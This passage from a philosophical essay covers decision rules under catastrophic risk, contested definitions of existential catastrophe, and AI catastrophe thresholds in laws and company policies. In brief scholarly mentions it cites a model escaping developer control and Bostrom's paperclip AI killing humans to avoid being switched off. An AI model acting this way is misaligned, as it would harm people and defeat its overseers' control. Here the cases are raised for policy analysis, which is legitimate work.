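The benefit can be as contentious as the loss. A halt often postpones a benefit instead of destroying it. If a technology would save a million lives a year, then during a five-year delay 5 million people die whom it would have saved, far fewer than it would save over its whole period of use. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, going ahead at once saves more lives on average only when the probability of catastrophe is below about 1 in 1,600. This calculation assumes that people use the five years to remove the hazard. If they learn nothing, they will face the same choice five years later.

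The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), observes that the typical case for precaution sets a short-term gain, often for an influential party, against a harm that is uncertain or distant. *B* is the same whether a thousand lives are saved in one rich city or across the world, although in the first case the people of the city would be exposing everyone else to the risk for their own benefit. Analysts who measure benefits in money usually ask what people are willing to pay, which gives more weight to those who can afford more. Frank reports a similar criticism, that climate models which treat society as a single representative consumer ignore how unequally wealth and vulnerability are spread.

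The threshold in the last row of the table is 11 per cent, so the formula implies that a government should be willing to take a one-in-nine chance of killing everyone in order to save a billion people. The expected gain and the expected loss are equal at that threshold, at about 890 million lives each, but few people would accept the gamble. Those who refuse might object that the people at risk have not agreed to it, that the end of humanity is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, or that expected value gives too little weight to very large losses.

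### Aversion to large and irreversible losses

Expected value treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of 8 billion deaths as equivalent to 8 million certain deaths, but someone may reasonably prefer the certain loss to the gamble. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies two possible reasons to give the worst case extra attention. People who dislike risk give more weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. People who dislike ambiguity decide as if the true odds were unfavourable when they can't assign sharp probabilities. More evidence may reassure people who dislike ambiguity, but it won't change how people feel about a known risk of disaster.

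Economists represent aversion to risk with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. In one common version, well-being is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption and today's level is 1. Losing half of all consumption lowers well-being by 1 unit, from −1 to −2. Losing 99 per cent, about twice as much, lowers it by 99 units, from −1 to −100. How steeply harm should rise with the size of the loss depends partly on how people behave and partly on how cautious a society ought to be.

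Some losses also cannot be undone. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. A government that halts a project can usually restart it when it knows more, which is a reason to wait that the simple formula leaves out. But inaction can be irreversible too. Weitzman points out that carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and releasing it may prove hugely expensive, while money spent on clean technology may prove partly wasted and cannot be recovered.

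### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman's paper is best known for what he called the "dismal theorem", which shows what can happen when a loss has no upper limit. He imagined a society trying to predict how its consumption will grow over the next two centuries, allowing for damage from climate change. If growth followed a bell curve and economists knew the curve's spread, the probability of an extreme disaster would be tiny and would shrink very fast as the disaster got worse.

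They have to estimate the spread from limited data, however, and can never rule out that it is larger than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a curve with "fat tails", on which the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks much more slowly. An extra unit of consumption also becomes more valuable as people get poorer. With the utility function −1/*C*, it is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99 per cent. On the scale Weitzman uses, the logarithm of consumption, this value rises exponentially while the probability falls only as a power of the distance, so the value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks. With any finite amount of data, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and the society should be willing to give up an unlimited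 amount today to secure it.

Nobody could act on that advice, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, at which civilisation would in effect die. He derived it from a number, here called *λ*, that describes how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. He modelled *λ* on the "value of a statistical life" that governments use to decide matters such as how much to spend on road safety. If *λ* is 100, people would accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death in return for 1 per cent more consumption. Weitzman took 100 as a rough figure for an individual life and thought the figure for a civilisation was presumably much higher.

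In his equations, with the same utility function, the share of its consumption that a society should pay to avoid a life-ending catastrophe of probability *p* is *pλ*/(1 + *pλ*). Weitzman's own example uses a probability of 0.5 per cent and a *λ* of 1,000, which gives about 83 per cent. At the same probability, a *λ* of 100 gives 33 per cent and a *λ* of 10,000 gives 98 per cent, so the choice of *λ* largely determines the policy. As *λ* grows without limit, the infinite result returns.

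Modellers can remove the infinity from the theorem by putting a limit on the loss, but Weitzman argued that the problem then returns as a very large finite number that depends on a limit nobody knows how to set. Frank notes that setting this limit raises ethical questions, such as whether the value of a civilisation is just the sum of the lives in it, and whether it is legitimate to infer that value from the wages people accept for dangerous jobs or from similar behaviour.

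The economist William Nordhaus raised a different objection, arguing from past economic disasters that the fat-tailed approach overstates the danger. Frank replies that this assumes future climate disasters will resemble those of a world without extreme warming, which is the kind of extrapolation Weitzman was warning against. Both have a point, because the historical record is some evidence about how well economies survive shocks but includes nothing like the 10 to 20 degrees of warming that worried Weitzman. He put the probability of 10 degrees at roughly 5 per cent and of 20 degrees at roughly 1 per cent, while calling the estimates "wildly uncertain".

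Simon Dietz tried the approach in a climate model, capping the possible loss at 99 per cent of consumption. For a scenario in which concentrations stabilise at 550 parts per million, Frank reports that Dietz's average estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide were $378 with very light discounting and $224 with somewhat heavier discounting. A US government group had reached about $43 using the same model without fat tails and with a higher discount rate. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the treatment of catastrophe matters a great deal and that Weitzman went too far when he said the debate about discounting might be secondary.

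Frank argues from inductive risk that when the evidence permits either a fat-tailed or a thin-tailed analysis, economists who advise governments should consider which mistake would be worse, and that this probably favours fat tails. He thinks a reasonable limit on the value assigned to civilisation answers the objection that society could ruin itself paying to avoid something that was never going to happen. He concedes that his argument is weakest where it treats an analysis as simply permissible or not, since one may be permissible but less well supported than the other.

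Weitzman thought only some possible catastrophes deserved this treatment. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put the chance of a giant asteroid strike very low, at around one ten-thousandth of his rough estimate of the chance of 20 degrees of warming over the same two centuries. The theorem matters most for the risks people understand least, and Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the other possible cases.

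### Pascal's mugging

Unlimited losses cause trouble outside climate models too. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. You do not believe him, but if you give his promise any probability above zero and set no limit on how much a reward can be worth to you, he can always name one large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. The same argument works if he threatens a loss instead. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that a large enough prize, however improbable, outweighs any certain good.

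Bostrom's numbers come close to this. He calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that calculation, an official who could either save 50 million people for certain or cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.999999 per cent should choose the cut. Bostrom says one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good. But he proposes avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb, and he accepts that there are other moral ends.

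One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, perhaps one in a billion. Most people live this way, but the result depends on how finely an assessor divides the possibilities. Ten routes to the same disaster, each with a chance of one in two billion, would all fall below the cut-off if the assessor considered them separately, though their combined chance of one in 200 million is above it. Weitzman thought such cut-offs were arbitrary and objected to treating a probability as zero merely because it is small and imprecise.

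Another reply is to put a ceiling on the loss, as Weitzman did. The threshold then cannot fall below a fixed level for a given benefit, and the mugger eventually gains nothing by promising more. The drawback is that all losses above the ceiling count the same. With a ceiling of 10¹² lives, destroying a future of 10¹⁶ lives would be no worse than destroying one ten-thousandth as large. That will seem absurd to somebody who shares Bostrom's assumptions, but sensible to anyone who thinks numbers lose their meaning long before they get that large.

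A defender of expected value can also dispute the probability that the mugger will keep his promise. The mugger offers no evidence and becomes less believable as he promises more, so the probability may fall faster than the reward grows. This objection works well against muggers but is less reliable against Weitzman's theorem, where the fat tail comes from ordinary statistical reasoning about limited data.

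Price's answer for AI, that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, is sound but limited, as the table shows. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent and the benefit is 1,000 lives, the possible deaths of people now alive are more than enough to justify stopping. The case for caution depends on counting people not yet born only when the probability is very small or the benefit very large, and the charge of fanaticism has much force only in those cases.

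### Maximin and its rivals

Someone who distrusts both the probabilities and the values might prefer a decision rule that relies less on them. The best known is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes and no probabilities.

Maximin's weakness is that it ranks options only by their worst outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the bad case has a probability of only 1 per cent. Bostrom objects that under maximin "we ought all to start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Nobody can eliminate every risk of extinction, so the worst case under any policy is that humanity is about to end, and maximin recommends whatever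 is best on that assumption.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, accordingly limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Decision-makers cannot know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

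Buying insurance fits these conditions well, but a technology that might save a billion lives does not, because almost everyone would care about the gain. Two of the conditions depend on what people care about and what they find unacceptable, so using maximin still requires the value judgments it seemed to avoid. According to the encyclopedia, Gardiner thinks the argument over climate precautions is largely about whether the conditions hold, including which outcomes are unacceptable.

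Steel objects that the conditions make the choice too easy, because nearly every rule recommends a cheap precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore gives no guidance for when precautions are expensive or may fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner has found a core. It argues that a handful of different precautionary practices in navigation together capture our intuitions better than his principle does, and that these practices cannot be ranked as stronger or weaker versions of one another.

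A rival rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to lost benefits. It compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and officials can add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment would save the lake, others think the lake will recover without it, and others think the lake will die either way. The lake's death scores −12 and the harm to animals −5.

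Under maximin the officials should leave the lake alone, because the worst result of treating it is −17, a dead lake and harmed animals, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Under minimax regret they should treat it, because doing nothing could leave them 7 short of the best possible result, if the treatment would have worked, while treating it could leave them at most 5 short. Under expected value they should treat it only if the chance that the lake will survive only with treatment is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Officials could therefore agree on every scientific finding and every score and still disagree about whether to treat the lake, because they disagree about whether to avoid the worst result, minimise the largest regret or seek the best average. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst result, while other writers prefer minimax regret because it takes benefits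 into account.

Steel tries to make the precautionary principle workable by requiring proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that a rule that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. "Ban anything that might cause irreversible harm" fails this test whenever the ban itself might cause irreversible harm. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions. To apply the principle, a government picks a safety target, defines harm as failing to meet it, and then uses the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the rule consistent.

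This improves on a bare demand for safety, and it rules out the common trick of considering the dangers of a technology while ignoring those of a ban. It also means the government doesn't have to say exactly how many lives civilisation is worth. But judging efficiency still requires comparing costs, and so deciding how to treat costs that fall on different people. Someone also has to choose the safety target, which means deciding which disasters are bad enough to guard against.

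## Deciding what counts as a catastrophe

A government that sets a safety target for catastrophes, or a panel that estimates the chance of one, must first define what a catastrophe is. Almost everyone would include an asteroid impact that kills all humans. It is less clear whether to include a world dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, or a future in which a few million people live simply and happily but the population never grows.

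Suppose an assessor believes that this century carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction, a 3 per cent chance of a permanent world tyranny and a 2 per cent chance that humanity will shrink to a small, contented population. She could put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1, 4 or 6 per cent, depending on which of these outcomes she counts as one, without changing her mind about how likely each outcome is.

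### Thick concepts and mixed claims

"Catastrophe" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a prison guard cruel, for example, condemns him and also gives some idea of how he treats prisoners. Thin words such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate a thing while hardly describing it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) gives intelligence, health and well-being as further examples of thick concepts. Size alone does not make an event a catastrophe, because the event must also be bad. People rightly celebrated the eradication of smallpox, although it wiped out a virus everywhere outside a few laboratories.

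The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that thick concepts cannot be divided into a neutral description and a separate judgment, as some philosophers have hoped. On their view, "cruel" might mean "causes great suffering" with disapproval added. But surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible suffering without being cruel, and a person can cruelly talk a gifted child out of developing her talent without causing any obvious pain. Putnam concluded that nobody can tell which acts are cruel without entering, at least in imagination, into the moral outlook of people who use the word. He called this the entanglement of fact and value.

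Putnam thought the distinction between facts and values was useful for particular purposes. A historian, for example, can ask how many prisoners a king executed without asking whether he should have. But Putnam rejected a dichotomy, the idea that every statement must be either wholly factual or wholly evaluative. "The king's cruelty provoked a rebellion" is a historical claim that documents can support or refute, and it also condemns the king.

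In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova finds the same mixture in science. She calls an empirical claim a "mixed claim" if it contains a term whose definition presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. Psychologists have measured well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, as life satisfaction, and as good functioning, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. A researcher who picks one takes a position on what is good for people, and her finding about commuters may depend on it.

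Alexandrova explains in *Value-Added Science*, a post on an LSE blog, that defining well-being is a different problem from inductive risk. Rudner's argument depends on the evidence being incomplete, so it would not apply to a scientist who knew for certain whether her hypothesis was true. But a scientist who knew exactly how every commuter felt and lived would still have to decide what well-being is.

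"Engineered pandemics have a 3 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century" is a mixed claim too. According to Lewens, values may bear directly on such claims. For example, the judgment that a world tyranny would be terrible is a reason to count it as a catastrophe, though not to expect one.

### Defining existential catastrophe by what is lost

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes the value judgment obvious. Ord's shorter formula in *The precipice* (2020), "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", covers extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia.

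Both definitions depend on what "potential" means. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tests several possible meanings on an imaginary case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its technology leaves people only about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it before humanity dies out. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, the takeover destroys none of it, because that future remains possible. Greaves thinks a 1 per cent chance of escape should not stop the takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. She rejects this meaning too, since people fear a lasting tyranny precisely because they do not expect humanity to act well under it.

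Greaves concludes that the only satisfactory reading of "potential" is expected value, and she prefers to use the term "expected value" instead. She defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Losing all of that value would be as bad as immediate, painless extinction.

Suppose that, in the takeover example, extinction has a value of 0, a free future has a value of 100, and humanity would certainly have had a free future without the takeover. If a future under the regime is worth 5, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6, which is a loss of 94 per cent. If life under the regime is tolerable and that future is worth 30, the loss is about 69 per cent. Greaves says that a "large fraction" might reasonably be 90 per cent or 50 per cent. The takeover by the harsher regime is an existential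 catastrophe at either threshold, but the takeover by the milder one counts only at 50 per cent.

The definitions split differently over a small, contented population. Suppose birth rates fall until only 10 million people remain, and they and their descendants live well for a billion years without advanced technology. Bostrom's account counts this future as an existential catastrophe because humanity permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Under Greaves's definition, the answer depends on what makes a future valuable. If value is the total of everyone's well-being, and a billion people at a time would otherwise have lived equally well, humanity has lost 99 per cent of it, but it has lost nothing if only the quality of people's lives matters and not their number.

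| Definition of existential catastrophe | World tyranny with a 1 per cent chance of escape | Small, contented population |
|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | No | No |
| Loss of the best future still possible | No | Only if a better future has become impossible |
| Permanent failure to reach technological maturity, or reaching it in an irredeemably flawed form | Yes, if a 99 per cent chance of lasting is permanent enough | Yes |
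| Loss of most of the future's actual value | Yes, unless people escape | Yes if numbers matter, otherwise no |
| Permanent loss of most of the future's expected value | Yes, if life under the regime is bad enough | Yes if numbers matter, otherwise no |

Some choices between definitions do not depend on ethical judgments. Greaves also imagines a dictatorship that only its inner circle knows to be permanent, while everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If the public discovered the truth, they would have to expect a much worse future than before. Under a definition based on how far an event should lower people's expectations, the discovery itself would therefore be an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by basing the definition on the difference the event would make to the future. Only the takeover then counts, because learning that the dictatorship is permanent does not make it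 permanent.

Her definition has a more serious limitation, which she acknowledges. It uses extinction as the standard for how bad an event must be, and so assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some people deny this because they think nobody is harmed by never existing, because they give great weight to preventing suffering, or because of what humans do to other animals. They might still dread a permanent tyranny, but they would need a different standard to judge how bad it was.

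### The charge that the definitions serve one group

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp argue that the standard definitions of existential risk build in the values of a small and influential group. They call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs behind it: that technology could give our descendants much better lives than human ones, that a future with more happy beings is better, and that securing this future matters more than almost anything in the present. On Bostrom's account, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put both in the same category.

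Cremer and Kemp are probably right about that, although their evidence on public opinion is indirect. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 per cent of respondents were men. Neither survey measures what most people want from the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp call for research on this. They accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but they object to experts quietly building such a view into figures that governments will use on everyone's behalf.

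To avoid taking sides, Ord suggests that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and only then hold a "Long Reflection", an extended public discussion about what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot identify threats to humanity's potential until they know what that potential is. This is a problem for disputed cases, such as a permanent return to life without agriculture. Ord counts that as a collapse, but someone who cares most about equality or virtue might not mind it. It is much less of a problem for an asteroid strike. As Cremer and Kemp concede, there are some disasters that nearly everyone would want to prevent, so work on those need not wait.

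They also think that a vague definition can be worse than a partisan one. A reader who dislikes Bostrom's emphasis on technology can see it and allow for it, whereas "loss of expected value" looks neutral even though applying it requires deciding what has value. Greaves does not claim that her definition is neutral, but an official who receives a probability of "existential catastrophe" may never see the assumptions about value behind it.

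Cremer and Kemp propose studying four subjects separately: what makes global catastrophes likely, what makes human extinction likely, how bad extinction would be, and which forms of society are good or bad. The first two are mainly scientific and the last two mainly ethical. Separating them would help prevent a common confusion. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although his figure also covers permanent collapse and dystopia. People with very different values could all use an estimate for extinction alone. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from existing. She and Bostrom could accept the same probability of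 extinction and disagree only about what would be lost.

The separation is useful, but it cannot be complete. Extinction is inevitable eventually, so assessors must decide what makes it premature. They must also decide who counts as human. Cremer and Kemp want to study the fate of *Homo sapiens*, whereas Greaves argues that our replacement by other intelligent and sentient beings, even artificial ones, need not be a catastrophe. An estimate of extinction risk that includes peaceful replacement could be much higher than one that leaves it out. Once assessors agree on these points, though, they can estimate the chance of extinction without settling how bad it would be.

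Cremer and Kemp take tyranny into account. They suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral views would reject, and they want a wider public to help decide which risks are worth taking. If researchers studied only extinction because it was easier to define, they would have little to offer somebody who fears tyranny more. Even the value-free ideal allows values to guide this choice of topic, but the choice would still affect which dangers governments hear about.

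### Whether a body count is neutral

Defining a catastrophe by the number of deaths seems to avoid these disputes. Researchers often define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills a large share of humanity. Cremer and Kemp give the example of 10 per cent, or about 800 million people today. In principle, people with opposite moral views could apply this definition and get the same answer.

Choosing a threshold based on the share of people killed involves value judgments. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population and would fall below the threshold. So would the killing of every person in a country of 10 million, even though their language and culture would end with them. A pandemic that killed a million children would count the same as one that killed a million people in their eighties, although an analyst who counted lost years of life would give the children's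 deaths several times as much weight. A measure based on deaths could also exclude a permanent tyranny, which might kill few people, and would exclude a decline in the world's population to 10 million through falling birth rates, which would kill nobody.

Even counting the deaths requires decisions. After a war or a cyberattack, some people die years later because hospitals closed or harvests failed. An assessor has to decide how long to keep counting and which deaths would have happened anyway.

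Governments and companies have had to choose cut-offs for AI despite these difficulties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

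New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the companies' rules for handling dangerous AI abilities, have used much higher thresholds.

| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as signed in 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage |
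| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first version, 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as an example |

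The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a different approach. It relies on the EU AI Act's category of "systemic risk", which has no minimum number of deaths and covers serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. One risk the code singles out is large-scale harmful manipulation, which could do great damage without killing anybody.

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) discusses the first version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, and objects that such numbers lack a clear and rigorous justification. She asks why the line should be at 10,000 deaths and not 100,000, or at hundreds of billions of dollars and not hundreds of millions. She adds that whoever sets the line has some power over how society values human life, and that a company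 might argue for a higher line so that its system falls into a lower risk category and escapes stricter rules. She wants international groups that include ethicists and economists to work out reasons for the figures and consider how often to revise them.

Some arbitrariness is unavoidable and harmless. Nobody can prove that a speed limit should be 50 kilometres an hour rather than 52, but a town still benefits from having one. The gap between 50 casualties and thousands is too large to dismiss as harmless arbitrariness. There might be a good reason for it, since a duty to publish information is much less burdensome than a duty to withhold a product, and a lower cut-off makes sense where false alarms do little harm. If that is the reason, lawmakers and companies should state it so that others can judge whether the figures fit.

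The relation between deaths and money also needs explaining. If California's lawmakers thought 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage were equally serious, they valued each death or serious injury at about $20 million. If the companies' "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean 2,000 people and $200 billion, the same calculation gives $100 million. The two limits need not be equally serious, because reaching either one is enough. But a limit in dollars gives more weight to the losses of rich people. A disaster would do $1 billion in damage by destroying 1,000 homes worth $1 million each or 50,000 homes worth $20,000 each, so many more poor people than rich people could lose their homes before the damage reached the limit.

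### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

California also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so if an AI model contributed to ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people, none would reach the cut-off, despite the total of 400 deaths. Anthropic's 2023 definition covered only devastation that an AI model had "directly caused". Kasirzadeh points out that this excludes cases where AI contributes indirectly, for example by setting off an arms race that ends in war, and cases where several models are dangerous only in combination.

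She develops the point in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts two ways AI might lead to an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a very powerful AI causes an abrupt disaster. In Bostrom's thought experiment, for example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips kills humans so that they cannot switch it off. Ord likewise uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", not for a combination of events that is bad in total.

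On the "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse permanently. For example, disinformation might erode trust in elections and the press while automation unsettles the economy and cyberattacks weaken infrastructure. Society could survive each of these serious harms alone, but they make one another worse. Eventually, a crisis that a stronger society would have survived causes failures that spread from one system to the next.

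Definitions that refer to an event handle gradual harm poorly. Suppose 20 disruptions each remove a tenth of the expected value that remains. Only about 12 per cent is left at the end, although no single disruption removed close to half. Greaves also discusses a definition that compares humanity's prospects at two times, which would capture the loss if those times were far enough apart. An assessor who compared each year only with the year before could miss it. Vredenburgh had a similar fear, that politicians would consider one AI system at a time.

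Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative hypothesis can reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about AI's present harms, because present harms might lead to extinction. Her argument gives regulators a reason to look for combinations of harms, but it does not establish how likely these are to cause a collapse. Societies have survived long periods of propaganda, unemployment and distrust, and she leaves open how much damage would be critical. Without at least a rough threshold, almost any social problem could qualify as an existential risk. Cremer and Kemp reach a related conclusion from the study of disasters, that it is naive to ask whether a hazard is an existential risk by itself. They would instead ask how much it raises the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable society already is.

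### Defining the technology

Many forecasts of catastrophe concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities comparable to a human's. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI depends on assumptions about what is valuable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's test for what they call "artificial capable intelligence" requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, which requires physical skills that some other definitions leave out.

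Whether a machine can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is a factual question, but treating that ability, or profit, as the measure of intelligence is a value judgment. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, critics think OpenAI's definition rests on the assumption that other kinds of work are less valuable. This criticism goes a little too far, because a company can choose an economic milestone for its economic effects without valuing unpaid work, such as raising children, any less.

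The choice matters more when people use the milestone to decide when to worry. Designing pathogens is a small part of economically valuable work, so a machine could become better at it than any human while still failing at most of that work. A government that waited for AGI in OpenAI's sense before requiring safeguards could therefore act too late, even if it measured progress towards AGI perfectly.

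### What a stipulated definition can achieve

An assessor can stipulate that "catastrophe" means an event that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Once her readers accept this, "the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent" is an ordinary factual claim. People with different moral views can examine the evidence for it, and panels that use the same wording can compare their results. Similarly, when a legislature sets a fixed number, companies can tell in advance roughly what the law covers.

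But the assessor cannot stipulate that these events matter most, and readers will still take "catastrophe" in its ordinary sense, as something they have strong reason to prevent. In *On the Science of Wellbeing*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Alexandrova argues similarly that human concepts need some vagueness and some evaluative content to mean anything to people. A psychologist who defines well-being as a questionnaire score can measure it precisely, but she can no longer assume that a higher score is good for anyone.

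In risk assessment, a narrow definition of catastrophe can lead to bad policy. Bostrom has argued that preventing some technological disasters might require policing and surveillance of everyone, and Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. If a government measured only the chance of mass death, its figures could improve steadily while the chance of a permanent tyranny rose.

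Greaves sees some use in definitions that replace evaluative words with descriptions, since they direct attention to the most important cases. But she points out that anyone who writes such a definition relies on their own beliefs about which cases are most important. Alexandrova accepts that value judgments of this kind will remain. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a post on the Brains Blog, she argues that scientists can still be objective if they make these judgments openly and can justify them in public.

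The assessor who gave 1 per cent to extinction, 3 per cent to tyranny and 2 per cent to a small, contented population would meet this standard better by publishing all three figures than a total of 6 per cent. A reader who sees nothing terrible in the small population could then exclude it from the total. The assessor would still have to explain how much oppression makes a government a tyranny, and some readers would disagree with her threshold.

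## Whether experts can report probabilities and leave the values to others

An assessor who publishes separate probabilities for extinction, tyranny and a small, contented population lets her readers decide how bad each would be. Perhaps she can also let them decide how much evidence is enough. She could report that a technology has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster, rather than declare it safe, and a government could compare this figure with its own threshold. Experts would then supply *p* in the formula and politicians would choose *B* and *L*, so the old division of labour would still be possible despite Rudner's argument.

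### One vaccine, for children or monkeys

Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the values to others. He agreed that anyone who accepts a hypothesis must weigh the consequences of error, so he concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. A manufacturer tests a sample and finds no active virus, which makes it probable that the whole batch is safe. Whether it is probable enough depends on what the vaccine is for, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't include that information. The vaccine might be for children, as most people assume, or for pet monkeys, and someone could be sure enough to inoculate a monkey but not a child.

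Suppose the test leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance that the batch of vaccine is contaminated. A doctor will use the vaccine only if the chance is below 1 in 1,000,000, and a vet will use it if the chance is below 1 in 1,000. If the scientist accepts the batch as safe, she misleads the doctor, and if she rejects it, the vet throws away a vaccine he should have used. Jeffrey points out that she can't solve this by adopting the strictest standard anyone might need, because that standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. If she reports the probability, both can make the right decision.

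This problem is hard to see in Rudner's examples from quality control, because everyone knows what a belt buckle is for. It is more obvious with a scientific law, which may bear on thousands of decisions. It also arises with hazards, since the same probability can be high enough to justify an investigation but too low to justify halting an activity.

Jeffrey also explained how people can act without accepting any hypothesis. If a skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating would be as good for her as a soaking would be bad, she should try the ice. She must either skate or stay off the ice, but she never has to conclude that it is thick enough.

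He did not think his position was fully satisfactory. It required a theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and even with such a theory it would be hard to put into practice. It also did not look much like science as most people know it. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

### Rudner's regress

Rudner anticipated this reply. If reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, then accepting that hypothesis also requires a value judgment. Saying that the probability is probably *p* would only postpone the problem again.

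Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. He still considered the regress one of the most serious difficulties for his view, but he thought that even if it defeated his view, it could not support the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

He could have been bolder, because having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. The skater is simply 80 per cent confident, much as someone can be fairly hungry without having reached a conclusion about it. She hasn't gathered evidence about her own confidence and accepted a finding about its level. Scientists therefore don't accept anything merely by holding degrees of belief, so the regress doesn't begin.

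But Rudner's argument is much stronger when applied to reporting a probability than to believing it. When an assessor writes "1 in 20,000" in a report, other people rely on it. The figure may misstate her opinion, or her opinion may fit the evidence badly. Before she signs the report, she has to decide whether to check the calculations again or wait for another experiment, and it is reasonable to take more care when a mistake could kill people.

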